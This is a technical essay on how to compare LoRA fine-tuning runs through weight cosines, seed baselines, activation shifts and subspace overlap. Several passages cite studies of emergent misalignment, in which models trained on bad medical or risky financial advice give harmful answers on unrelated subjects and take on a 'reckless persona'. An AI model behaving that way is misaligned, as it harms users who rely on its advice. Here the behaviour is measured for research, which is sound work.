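For LoRA's A matrices, the main danger is mistaking a shared starting point for shared learning. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (Ban and Ji, 2025) describes two earlier methods, HydraLoRA and FedSA-LoRA, whose designers noticed that A matrices trained on different tasks were very similar. The designers attributed this to shared knowledge and built their methods around sharing A. Ban and Ji fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on classification and summarisation. When both tasks started from the same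 A, they ended with very similar A matrices. When the starting values differed, even two runs on the same task ended with dissimilar ones. A barely changed during training, so its similarity mainly reflected the random values the runs had started from.

The cosine between the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ avoids the ambiguity and takes little compute. Kawamoto and colleagues note that the inner product of the two equals the trace of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ). Both factors are r × r, so the inner product can be computed without building the full weight updates.

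The original LoRA paper already contained a comparison of two seeds. Hu and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on GPT-3 twice and compared the A matrices. They didn't compare the entries but the spaces spanned by the leading singular vectors. If U₁ holds the top i directions of one run as columns and U₂ the top j of the other, the overlap is

φ = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / min(i, j),

which is 1 if one space contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. Some leading directions appeared in both runs, more of them in the query matrices than in the value matrices. As a control, Hu and colleagues made the same comparison for two random Gaussian matrices and found no common directions. They suggested that the leading directions were the useful ones and that the others might be mostly noise.

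This comparison is sounder than comparing A's entries, because the space spanned by all of A's rows is the input space of ΔW when B has full rank. Which directions count as leading still depends on how the update is split into B and A. For random spaces in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, the expected overlap is at most 64 / 12,288 ≈ 0.005, so even a modest overlap is well above chance. Hu and colleagues found agreement on the input side, where Nikolich and colleagues found very little, but Hu and colleagues also used a higher learning rate. Their rate of 2×10⁻⁴ was 400 times the rate at which the input directions had a cosine of 0.07, so A could change far more during training.

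### Six losses at one seed

The seed experiment was a check on the main comparison in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, which used only seed 42. Nikolich and colleagues took about 40,000 mathematics problems, had a stronger model write four answers to each, and marked each answer as right or wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B on these answers with six losses:

| Loss | Use of the answers | Cosine with SFT | Output directions | Input directions |
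|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | All answers equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RFT | Only correct answers | 0.977 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| RIFT | All answers, weighted by reward | 0.967 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Offline GRPO | All answers, weighted by reward relative to the group | about 0.74 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DFT | All answers, each token weighted by the model's own probability | 0.572 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.94 |
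| DPO | Pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer | about 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.66–0.70 |

The last two columns, averaged over 144 matrices, compare the top singular directions with those of SFT, RFT and RIFT. The same pattern of cosines appeared in a second model, Llama-3.2-3B.

DFT differs from SFT by a single factor and uses no rewards, yet its update was farther from SFT's than the update from any of the reward-weighted losses. The paper also reports that 67% of offline GRPO's update is perpendicular to SFT's. This is the cosine of 0.74 in another form, since √(1 - 0.74²) ≈ 0.67. The 67% is a share of the update's length, and the corresponding share of its squared length is 45%.

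Besides having a different loss, DPO used about 1,800 pairs rather than 75,000 answers, and its learning rate was ten times lower than the others'. In the seed experiment, changing the learning rate tenfold with the same loss gave updates with a cosine of only about 0.55 and norms that differed about threefold. An SFT run at DPO's learning rate might likewise have a cosine of only 0.55 with the main SFT run. DPO's cosine of 0.06 is far below that, so the learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

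The losses that the paper quotes for the path from RIFT to DPO (3.82, 7.06 and 8.64) rise steadily to DPO's own loss, so they show no peak between the two models, even though a barrier also seemed to separate them. DPO's activations did differ substantially from those of offline GRPO and DFT in the last third of the network, while SFT's and RIFT's were nearly identical in every layer.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model scored 94.0%, the model trained with DPO scored 93.5%, and those trained with the other five losses scored between 87% and 88%. DPO's update was about 13 times shorter than the others, which could explain its smaller drop in accuracy, since a model that has barely moved should score about the same as the base model. These scores therefore don't show whether moving along the SFT direction, as the other five did, lowers accuracy. On a harder test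 of 30 problems, DPO scored 30.0% in the main comparison and 13.3% with a second set of adapters, a difference of five problems.

### How a shared start raises agreement

All six losses started from the same A, which explains why SFT resembled RFT at the same seed far more than it resembled SFT at a different seed. In the seed experiment, SFT and RFT had a cosine of 0.996 at a fixed seed, while two runs of the same loss at different seeds had cosines of 0.07 to 0.36.

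The one-step formula shows why. Let c be the cosine between the changes G₁ and G₂ that two methods would make without LoRA. If A stays near its start, the expected cosines are roughly:

| | Same seed | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Same method | 1 | r/n |
| Different methods | c | c × r/n |

When two methods share a seed, their updates pass through the same AᵀA, so their cosine stays close to c. When the seeds differ, the random matrices shrink every cosine by the same factor. If A changes during training, that factor is larger than r/n, but the cosines still shrink. Comparing two methods at one seed with one method at two seeds therefore mixes the same-seed and different-seed columns, and almost any two related methods will look more alike than two runs of the same method. Training every method at every seed would fill in the whole table.

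Two methods run with the same seed usually also train on the examples in the same order, so any effect of that order appears in both methods' updates and can raise their agreement further.

The seed especially affects the input directions. Nikolich and colleagues conclude from their values of 0.94 to 1.00 that all the losses except DPO read from nearly the same input subspace. That is true of these runs, but the value of 0.07 between seeds shows that a new seed would replace most of that subspace. The shared A can't be the only cause of the agreement, because two unrelated inputs passed through the same rank-32 matrix would typically give a cosine within about 0.18 of zero. The losses must also have been responding to similar activations. The output directions are better evidence about the methods, because they hardly depended on the seed. By that measure, SFT, RFT and RIFT change the model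 in much the same way, and DFT and DPO differ from them.

### Does online GRPO depart from SFT?

Nikolich and colleagues also did one run, at seed 42, of standard GRPO, which they call online GRPO. Its update had a cosine similarity of 0.025 with SFT's. They conclude that generating new answers during training, rather than GRPO's loss, moves the update away from SFT's.

Because this run and the SFT run shared a seed, A can't explain the low cosine. The relevant baseline is a pair of GRPO runs that start from the same A but sample different answers. Suppose their updates have an expected cosine of q. A single run then has a cosine of about √q with the average GRPO update, so even if GRPO moved the model in exactly the same direction as SFT on average, one run would have a cosine of only √q with SFT. Dividing the observed 0.025 by √q estimates how well the average GRPO update agrees with SFT:

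| Agreement between GRPO runs, q | Highest expected cosine with SFT, √q | Estimated cosine of average GRPO update with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

These figures ignore noise in the SFT run, and accounting for it would make the estimates in the last column larger. A cosine of 0.07, or even 0.01, between two GRPO runs would be good evidence that GRPO's average direction differs from SFT's under this recipe. A cosine of 0.0006 would show only that GRPO runs are noisy.

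The paper doesn't measure q. The closest substitute it reports is the cosine between online GRPO and online DAPO, a GRPO variant that also generates its own answers, which was -0.16 at the same seed. If DAPO were close enough to GRPO to count as a repeat, this would show no sign of a common direction. The value is also much too far from zero to come from noise spread over millions of dimensions. Either the two methods push the model in partly opposite directions, or the noise in such runs is concentrated in a few dozen effective dimensions (1/0.16² ≈ 39). If the noise is that concentrated, a second GRPO run might have a very different cosine with SFT.

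The recipes also differed in training length and learning rate. Online GRPO ran for 600 steps, while SFT's results come from step 1,000. The paper gives GRPO's learning rate as 1×10⁻⁶ in one place and 10×10⁻⁶ in another, and SFT's was 5×10⁻⁶. It also reports that GRPO's update, with a norm of 0.30, was about ten times smaller than SFT's "at the same LR", but neither GRPO rate equals SFT's. SFT runs whose learning rates differed tenfold still had a cosine of 0.55, so the difference in learning rate alone probably wouldn't reduce the cosine to 0.025. It could explain some of the difference in update size, and the small update may be why online GRPO kept the base model's accuracy, at 93.7% on GSM8K.

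Even a large, repeatable difference wouldn't show that generating answers during training caused it. SFT used another model's answers and online GRPO used Qwen3-4B's own, so the methods differed in which model generated the answers as well as when. An SFT run on answers that Qwen3-4B generated before training would help separate these two effects.

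## Activation shifts and outputs agree more than weights

Two LoRA runs of the same recipe can have almost unrelated weight updates and still change a model in much the same way, because most of the difference between the updates acts on inputs that rarely occur. Comparing activations on real inputs avoids this problem, but a run's activation shift varies by layer, token and input. Researchers therefore have to choose which shifts to compare, and the same two runs can have a cosine of 0 or 1 depending on that choice.

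### Which activations, on which inputs

For an input x, let h₀(x) be the base model's activations at a chosen layer and token, and hᵢ(x) those of run i at the same place. The run's activation shift on x is

sᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) - h₀(x).

Most studies use the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They take it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, or average it over all the prompt's tokens.

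The results can depend heavily on which layer and tokens are measured. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned narrowly bad behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice, and had become harmful on other subjects too. They asked whether test prompts that resembled the training prompts also had more similar activation shifts to them. At layer 32 of 64, resemblance explained 84% of the variation in shift similarity when they used the last token, but only 25% when they averaged over tokens. At layer 64, it explained 26% with the last token.

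With many inputs, there are two ways to compute agreement. *Per-input agreement* takes the cosine of the two runs' shifts on each input and averages the cosines. *Averaged agreement* first averages each run's shifts over the inputs and then takes a single cosine. Suppose two runs have these shifts:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | (1, 1) | (1, -1) | (1, 0) |
| Run 2 | (1, -1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

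The per-input agreement is 0 because the cosine is 0 on each input, but the agreement between the averaged shifts is 1. The first coordinate moves the same way in both runs and on both inputs. The second differs between runs and changes sign from one input to the other, so averaging over the inputs removes it.

If the shared part is the same on every input and the noise is independent across inputs, the Spearman–Brown formula applies again, with inputs in place of runs. A per-input cosine of 0.2 then rises to 0.75 after averaging over 12 inputs and to 0.96 after 100.

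Averaging shifts over inputs can also lower agreement. If run 1 shifts by (1, 3) and (1, -3) on two inputs and run 2 by (-1, 3) and (-1, -3), the cosine is 0.8 on each input, but the averages are (1, 0) and (-1, 0), with cosine -1. The part of the shift that the runs share has opposite signs on the two inputs, so averaging cancels it. Real shifts also vary between inputs. Zhang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the shifts on test prompts from the main directions of the shifts on training prompts. At the last token, the reconstructions kept improving with more directions, and their cosines with the actual shifts reached about 0.7 to 0.9 at 128 directions.

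### From weights to predictions in fifteen runs

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* follows one recipe from its weights to its outputs. The base model, Qwen3-Omni, processes video, audio and text. The recipe adds rank-16 adapters up to layer 32, takes the features (the activations) at that layer, and trains a *readout*, a linear map from those features to activity in 1,000 brain regions of people watching television. The paper compares 15 seeds, which give 105 pairs:

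| Change relative to the frozen base model | Mean agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Weight updates | 0.026 |
| Output of a single module, on real inputs | 0.151 |
| Features after one layer | 0.355 |
| Features after sixteen layers | 0.595 |
| Features at layer 32, where the readout takes them | 0.860 |
| Features at the final layer | 0.74–0.82 |
| Predictions, using one readout for all seeds | 0.934 |

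The last figure is a correlation and the others are cosines. The change at layer 32 was 45% as long as the features, so small changes would not explain the agreement.

Independent noise averaging out does not explain the rise through the network. If each layer added the same shared change plus independent noise, then after N layers the shared part would be N times as long and the noise only √N times as long. The expected cosine would again follow the Spearman–Brown formula, rising from 0.355 at layer 1 to 0.81 at layer 8. The paper's fitted model of this kind predicted 0.82 to 0.87 at layer 8, but the observed values were only 0.43 to 0.54.

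Agreement rose more slowly in the early layers than independent noise would predict, and then faster. Under independent noise, the ratio of shared to unshared squared length should double between layers 16 and 32. Instead it roughly quadrupled, from 0.595 / 0.405 ≈ 1.5 to 0.860 / 0.140 ≈ 6.1. This may be because the training loss depends on the adapters only through the features at layer 32, so runs can differ in the earlier layers as long as they produce similar features at layer 32. The decline in agreement across the 16 frozen layers above layer 32 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

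The runs' features are similar enough for one run to use another's readout. Pairing an adapter with the readout trained alongside another seed's adapter lowered the score (a correlation with measured brain activity) by 0.0012, and pairing it with a readout refitted for another seed after training lowered it by 0.0024. Both losses are small compared with the adapters' gain of 0.0356 over the frozen model. The paper describes them as within the spread between seeds, but elsewhere it treats differences above 0.00077 as distinguishable.

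Each run's predictions differed from the consensus of all seeds by about a tenth of their size. This difference had a correlation of -0.003 with brain activity, so it contained no useful signal. Averaging over seeds removes only this difference, and adding seeds beyond about 12 brought no further benefit.

Agreement between outputs is harder to interpret when most answers are correct. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), adapters that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. But each was wrong on only about 40, so any two would agree on about 920 even if they had no errors in common. The overlap between their errors is more informative. Of the items that at least one of two runs missed, both missed about 60%.

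Long written answers may agree less across seeds. In the Greek reasoning runs of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, scores varied between seeds about twice as much as expected from the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling of answers can't explain the variation. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference between runs can change which one the model chooses, and that choice affects the rest of the answer.

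### Near-perfect agreement after averaging

The highest activation cosines between seeds come from a study of beliefs about the self. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained rank-16 adapters on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, that expressed one of six beliefs, such as being incapable or lovable. The models then answered multiple-choice questions that each offered one reply per belief. In all ten models, training raised the share of replies matching the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points, even on kinds of questions that the training data didn't cover.

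For three models, Wu and colleagues measured the activation shift at the last token before the reply and averaged it over the 12 questions that most resembled the training data. The averaged shifts from two seeds had cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.98 in the final layers.

These agreements were measured after averaging over 12 questions. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, a per-input cosine of 0.73 would be enough to give 0.97 after that averaging. A cosine of 0.73 is still high, but lower than the 0.860 in the brain-encoding runs. The two studies also used different layers and inputs, so we can't tell from their cosines which recipe is more repeatable.

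A high cosine doesn't show that a direction affects behaviour. Wu and colleagues tested whether it does by *steering*, which meant adding the direction from one seed to the activations of a model that had not been fine-tuned, at three layers and three strengths. The model's choices moved reliably toward the matching belief in seven of the nine settings for Llama-3.1-8B, and in five of nine for each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The largest effects were 13.9, 5.8 and 7.5 points respectively, or 30% to 60% of the effect of training. Because each is the best of nine settings, these figures probably overstate the effect of a setting chosen in advance.

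Steering therefore shows that the direction can produce part of the behaviour, but not that the seeds agree in the layers where steering worked. Wu and colleagues steered between one-third and two-thirds of the way through the network but measured agreement in the final layers, and in the brain-encoding runs agreement differed greatly between layers.

Another of their experiments does test whether what one seed learns applies to another. They split the weight updates into a part common to all six beliefs, a part that depends on the belief's sign (negative or positive), and a part specific to each belief. They estimated these parts from two seeds and removed the belief-specific part from a third. Among replies with the right sign, the trained belief's share fell from 51.1% to 44.8% in Llama, from 50.5% to 43.4% in Qwen and from 49.8% to 46.5% in Gemma, where chance is 33.3%. Removing the part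 specific to another belief of the same sign lowered the share by at most 1.5 points. So even the weight updates have something in common across seeds that contributes to the behaviour.

### A stable score can hide an unstable direction

Some studies reduce the activation shift to a single number. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for changes in social bias. It represents each sentence by the cosines between its activations and those of 1,000 fixed anchor sentences. A model's bias toward a social group is the average distance from sentences about the group to negative sentences, minus the average distance to positive ones. The *bias shift* is the bias after fine-tuning minus the bias before.

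In a Llama model, the bias shift averaged 0.291 after training on harmless data and -0.051 after training on harmful data, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across three seeds in both cases. The gap between the averages was over a hundred times the standard deviation, so one run per dataset is enough to tell the datasets apart by their bias shift.

The activations could still have shifted in different directions each time. The score uses only cosines between activations of the same model, and these stay the same if all the activations rotate together. Suppose one run rotates every activation in a plane by 10° clockwise and another by 10° anticlockwise. Both have a bias shift of 0, yet their activation shifts have a cosine of -0.98 on every input. More generally, the score is a single number and the activations have thousands of dimensions, so runs with the same score can shift the activations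 in almost any direction.

Jeliński and colleagues compared their bias-shift score with a measure of total change that ignores direction, to check that the score captures more than how far the activations moved. Given one checkpoint that had become more biased and one that hadn't, the bias-shift score ranked them correctly 96% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 86% for total change. The score therefore captures some information about direction, but only whether groups moved closer to positive or to negative sentences.

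Two models trained on different data can have the same score. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. On ten held-out pairs of answers, their preference for the misaligned answer rose by 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290, respectively. When the models wrote their own answers, 34.5% of the financial model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 27% for each of the other two.

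### What all the runs have in common

Directional agreement can be high because every fine-tuning run of a certain kind changes the model in the same way. If all the training data consist of short first-person answers, every method will make the model's answers short and first-person. Split an activation shift into this common part, a part specific to the method, and seed noise, and suppose the parts are perpendicular. With the squared lengths below, the expected cosines are:

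| Common part | Method's part | Seed noise | Within-method cosine | Between-method cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Adding the common part raises both cosines without changing how the methods differ. In the second row, only a tenth of the squared length is specific to the method, although the within-method cosine of 0.90 may suggest a clear signature. This share equals the difference between the two cosines.

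Answer format can be a large common part. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared "misalignment directions", which they computed as differences between average activations within a fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B on several datasets and, for some, rewrote the same content as programming tasks:

| Datasets compared | Model | Mean cosine across layers |
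|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | -0.04 |
| Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | Qwen | -0.12 |

Training on bad medical advice gave a direction closer to the one from odd tastes in music, in the same conversational format, than to the one from the same medical advice written as code. Format may not be the whole reason, because changing it also cut the resulting misalignment by about half on average, and a weaker effect gives a noisier direction. For each dataset, the cosine between two runs with different seeds would show how much noise alone lowers agreement, and how close 0.77 is to the most that two different datasets could reach.

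The same pattern can appear in outputs. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, runs trained on the same number of examples shared 60% of their errors, and runs trained on different numbers of examples shared 57%. All nine runs, across three training sizes, got the same 18 questions wrong. Most of the shared errors therefore reflect hard questions or the base model rather than the particular training recipe.

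Wu and colleagues measured a common effect by training adapters on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. These adapters raised choices of the "worthy" replies by 14 to 24 points. Models with a belief adapter still chose that adapter's belief more often than models with a neutral one did, in all 18 combinations of belief and seed in each of three models. The corresponding test for activations is the cosine between a belief run and a neutral run. If that were 0.9, most of the 0.97 cosine between seeds would be unrelated to the belief.

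Even random changes to the weights can produce similar activation shifts, because they pass through the same network. In a model with 5,120 activations per layer, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found an agreement of 0.16 between random adapters of matched size, and 0.11 after removing one direction they all shared. Three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice agreed at 0.90, with or without that direction removed. That is far higher than the agreement between random adapters, but comparing them with random adapters doesn't reveal how much of their agreement comes from the advice format that all three shared.

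It may seem that subtracting the average of two methods would remove what they have in common. If a and b are their shifts, the remainders are

a - (a + b)/2 = (a - b)/2 and b - (a + b)/2 = -(a - b)/2.

Subtracting the average of two methods' activation shifts from each shift leaves two remainders that are exactly opposite. Their cosine is therefore -1 whatever the methods are, even if the two shifts come from two seeds of the same method. If a third method X has a cosine of 0.2 with one remainder, it has -0.2 with the other, so X will seem to resemble one method and oppose the other. With three unrelated shifts of equal length, subtracting the average of all three gives a cosine of -0.5 between each pair of remainders.

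Separate control runs, such as the neutral adapters, give a better estimate of the common part. But if the same control is subtracted from both shifts, its noise can create false agreement, as it did when Khan and colleagues subtracted the same run of Laya from two others. If the shifts and the controls differ only in seed noise, subtracting the average of N control runs from both shifts gives an expected cosine of 1/(N + 1), which is 0.5 for one control and 0.1 for nine. Using different control runs for each shift avoids this problem.

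### Do weight directions matter if the functions agree?

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* recommends comparing adapters by their activations rather than their weights. One could argue that if two models compute nearly the same function, it doesn't matter that their weight updates are almost perpendicular.

Output agreement is the right measure for claims about behaviour on the tested inputs. Someone who wants to know whether a new seed would give different predictions of brain activity can use the correlation of 0.934 and ignore the 0.026. But the correlation covers only inputs like those in the test. The two runs in the three-weight example agreed exactly on three inputs and moved in opposite directions on a fourth. The brain-encoding runs could likewise differ on unusual inputs in ways they do not on television programmes.

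Claims about where or how the weights changed need evidence from the weights. Nadaf found a small set of activation directions associated with a reckless persona. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, although the model also stopped learning the narrow task. When he instead prevented the weight updates from writing along these directions, the rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments trained different sets of weight matrices, but knowing which activation directions mattered was not enough to find the weight changes responsible.

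The LoRA weights from two runs of one method can have a cosine near zero when only the seed differs, so a cosine near zero between two methods trained with different seeds doesn't show that the methods change different weights.

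## Which baseline answers which question

In the opening example, the cosine of 0.34 between X and A is very high compared with chance, but may be low compared with a rerun of A. Four kinds of baseline are common, and they support different conclusions:

| Baseline | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Random vectors or matrices | Whether the updates share any structure |
| Training on unrelated data | Whether that structure depends on the data |
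| Training with the supposed content removed | Whether it depends on that particular content |
| The same recipe at another seed | How much agreement to expect when only chance differs |

The team's conclusion about X needs reruns of the same recipe. Against random vectors alone, almost any two fine-tuning runs look alike.

### Overlap between the strongest directions

Altaf provides all four baselines for a single measure. For each weight matrix, take the 16 strongest output directions of two updates (their top left singular vectors) and write them as the columns of U₁ and U₂. The overlap is

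‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / 16,

averaged over all attention and MLP matrices. Hu and colleagues used the same formula to compare two LoRA runs on GPT-3. An overlap of 1 means that the two sets of directions span the same space. An overlap of 0.25 could mean that the spaces have four of their 16 directions in common and are otherwise perpendicular, or that every direction in one space lies 60° from the other.

| Updates compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
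|---|---|---|
| SFT and random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Different data (instructions, Wikipedia, code) | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Wikipedia and the same text with scrambled words | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| DPO and DPO with half the preferences swapped | 0.27 | not run |
| DPO, two seeds | 0.28 | not run |
| Same kind of data, two seeds | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |

Input directions gave the same ordering, with smaller overlaps between runs on different data.

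### Random baselines are easy to beat

Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of an m-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 16/m, so the chance level depends on the shape of the matrix. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it is 0.125 for the key and value matrices, which have only 128 outputs, and 0.003 for the two MLP matrices with 4,864 outputs. Averaging over all seven types of matrix gives the 0.04 in the table. An overlap of 0.12 would be about chance level in a key matrix but about 36 times chance in one of those MLP matrices. A random baseline therefore has to match the shapes of the matrices being compared.

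Even updates from largely unrelated tasks overlap far more than expected by chance. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) compares versions of a vision transformer fine-tuned for eight tasks. The overlap between two tasks averages 0.179, about ten times the 0.018 expected by chance. The lowest overlap, between handwritten digits and photographs of scenes, is 0.130.

Two models can beat a random baseline without sharing an ancestor. Altaf found that the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, an openly released language model, didn't descend from the main release of its base model, since the two sets of weights had a cosine of 0.00. The difference between them still looked like a fine-tuning update when summarised by its *stable rank*, the squared length of a matrix divided by the squared length of its strongest direction. Altaf reports this as a share of the maximum possible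 rank, and lower values mean that more of the update lies in its strongest direction. The difference between the unrelated checkpoints scored 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the real SFT update and 0.336 for random matrices.

Random baselines are more useful for testing whether a result follows from an update's size alone. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of Earth observation models, scored how well the dominant directions of a weight matrix survive fine-tuning. Random updates of the same norm gave average scores of 0.667 for attention matrices and 0.721 for MLP matrices, whereas real updates gave 0.388 and 0.366. Real fine-tuning therefore disturbed these directions more than the size of the updates would explain. One model was an exception, but its matrices were only 128 wide, so the 32 directions in the score covered a quarter of the space.

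If a random update can reproduce a result, the result needs no further explanation. Altaf tested the argument that post-training must be superficial because it barely changes the *effective rank* of a model's weights, a measure of how many directions they use. In Qwen3-0.6B, real post-training changed this rank by 0.13%. A random update of the same size changed it by only 0.50%, yet cut the base model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5% to under 5%. An almost unchanged effective rank therefore can't show that a change was superficial.

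### Unrelated data and scrambled text

The runs on different data started from the same base model and used the same optimiser and roughly the same number of training tokens, so their overlap shows what fine-tuning this base model tends to do regardless of the data. This overlap accounts for about two-thirds of the above-chance overlap between two seeds on Qwen, (0.21 - 0.04) / (0.29 - 0.04), using the averages of the ranges in the table, and about a quarter on SmolLM2. The data therefore had much more influence on SmolLM2's strongest directions than on Qwen's.

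Training length may explain some of the difference between datasets, but it probably isn't the main explanation. Python files are long, so the code runs took about 700 steps, compared with about 1,850 for SFT. The SFT and Wikipedia runs had similar numbers of steps, yet their overlaps of 0.22 and 0.13 were close to those of the other pairs.

Scrambling the words of the Wikipedia articles is a more specific control. The documents and word frequencies stay the same, but there are no sentences to learn from. On SmolLM2, the Wikipedia update had an overlap of 0.18 with the scrambled-text update and 0.49 with the update from a second Wikipedia run, even though the second run used different articles and so had fewer words in common with the first than the scrambled text did. Word order therefore seems to strongly affect the update's directions. On Qwen, the overlaps were 0.21 and 0.30, and scrambled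 Wikipedia was no closer to real Wikipedia than instruction data was.

Scrambling also made the task much harder, which weakens this conclusion. Qwen's average training loss was 5.4 on scrambled text, compared with 2.2 on real text, and the strongest direction held 9% of the update's squared length, compared with 4%. Either change could lower the overlap. Ideally, a control would remove only the content under study.

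### DPO with half the preferences swapped

Altaf's DPO control comes closer to this ideal. It swapped the labels in a random half of the preference pairs, which left no overall preference to learn, but kept the same starting model, prompts and answers as the real DPO run. The updates from the two runs had nearly the same stable rank, 0.053 and 0.055.

The real DPO update had an overlap of 0.28 with a second real DPO run and 0.27 with the control, which learned no preferences. Because these overlaps are almost equal, the 0.28 is not evidence that the two real runs learned the same preferences, even though it is well above the chance level of 0.04. Most of it could come from the DPO loss, the format of the answers or the starting model, all of which the control shares.

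The real DPO runs did better than the control on held-out pairs, so their weights must differ from the control's in some way that affects behaviour. The 16 strongest directions of each matrix may not capture that difference, so we can't conclude from them that real preferences had no effect on the weights.

Comparing the two overlaps also doesn't isolate the effect of the preferences, because the control used the same 10,000 pairs as the first DPO run, while the second DPO run used a new sample and a new seed. Training on the same text may have raised the control's overlap by about as much as the missing preferences lowered it. A swapped control on the second sample would test this, because neither it nor the second DPO run would have trained on the first run's sample.

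Another limitation is that the overlap ignores sign. An update and its exact opposite have the same singular directions, so their overlap is 1 although their cosine is -1. This matters for DPO because swapping the labels of a pair reverses its initial effect on the weights. Let G₁ be the combined gradient step from the pairs that keep their labels and G₂ the step from the rest. The real run starts by moving along G₁ + G₂, and the control starts by moving along G₁ - G₂. The inner product of these two steps is

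(G₁ + G₂) · (G₁ - G₂) = ‖G₁‖² - ‖G₂‖²,

which should be close to zero for two random halves of the data. The real and control updates could therefore have a cosine near zero and still use similar directions. Measuring the cosines as well would show whether two real DPO runs agree in a way that a real run and a control do not.

Finally, the experiment covers one model with half a billion parameters and fairly weak preference training. A DPO loss starts at log 2 ≈ 0.693, when the model is still identical to its reference. The two real runs had average training losses of 0.69 and 0.70, no better than at the start, although they did improve on held-out pairs. Stronger preference training might have a clearer effect.

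### How high agreement can go

Agreement between reruns of one method gives a rough idea of the highest agreement to expect with another method, but that maximum also depends on the other method's reliability. Suppose methods A and B move the model in exactly the same direction on average, and their updates have reliabilities r_A and r_B. Under the noise model, the expected cosine between the updates from one run of each is √(r_A × r_B), which is 0.45 if r_A is 0.25 and r_B is 0.81.

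In this example, A agrees more with B (0.45) than with another run of A (0.25), because B's updates contain less noise. Someone who had rerun only A would find 0.45 surprisingly high, and someone who had rerun only B might conclude that the methods differ. A fair comparison needs reruns of both, and the number depends on how much the cosines vary.

Altaf's code runs may be a real case. On Qwen, two short runs with different seeds had an overlap of 0.26, but the first of them had an overlap of 0.37 with a run on 2.7 times as much code. On SmolLM2, the figures were 0.34 and 0.54. The overlap with the longer run may be higher because that run's update was less noisy, or because it shared examples or a seed with the first short run.

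A baseline for one measure can't replace a baseline for another. A second seed changed the stable rank by at most 0.0014 on Qwen and 0.0003 on SmolLM2, even though the strongest directions changed considerably. This is possible because stable rank depends only on the strengths of the singular directions, not on where they point.

A measure this steady can detect small differences. On SmolLM2, the stable ranks for Wikipedia, instructions and code were 0.020, 0.025 and 0.034, so even the smallest gap between datasets was over 15 times the largest change between seeds. On Qwen, all three were between 0.093 and 0.097, and Altaf found no clear difference between them. Nearly identical stable ranks are therefore not evidence that two runs moved the weights in the same direction, or even that they trained on the same kind of data.

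### What the reruns should vary

Altaf's second runs also used new data samples, so the overlap of 0.26 to 0.32 on Qwen shows how much two runs agree when they train on different samples of the same kind of data. Two runs on the same examples might agree more.

Whether a team should also draw new data depends on the claim it wants to make. Anything that stays fixed across the reruns becomes part of the common update μ, and can look like an effect of the method:

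| What changes between reruns | What stays fixed | Claim the baseline suits |
|---|---|---|
| Data order | Examples, adapter's starting values, base model | This recipe with this adapter start |
| Data order and adapter start | Examples, base model | This recipe |
| Data order, adapter start and data sample | Kind of data, base model | This method on this kind of data |

For LoRA, the adapter's starting values need the most care. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* shows that two methods with the same starting values can have a much higher cosine than two runs of one method with different starting values. If the runs of two methods share starting values, their baseline reruns should share them too. Alternatively, every run can have new starting values, but all the cosines will then be lower.

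Factors can interact, so varying one at a time and adding up the effects may not be enough. In the BERT experiments of Dodge and colleagues, fixing either the final layer's starting values or the data order reduced the standard deviation of accuracy only from 6.9 points to 6.6 or 6.7. In terms of variance (the square of these figures), the two factors acting separately explain only about 15% of the total. Most of the rest depended on the combination of the two. A baseline that varies only the data order could miss much of this variation, so it is safer to jointly vary every factor that the claim is supposed to generalise over.

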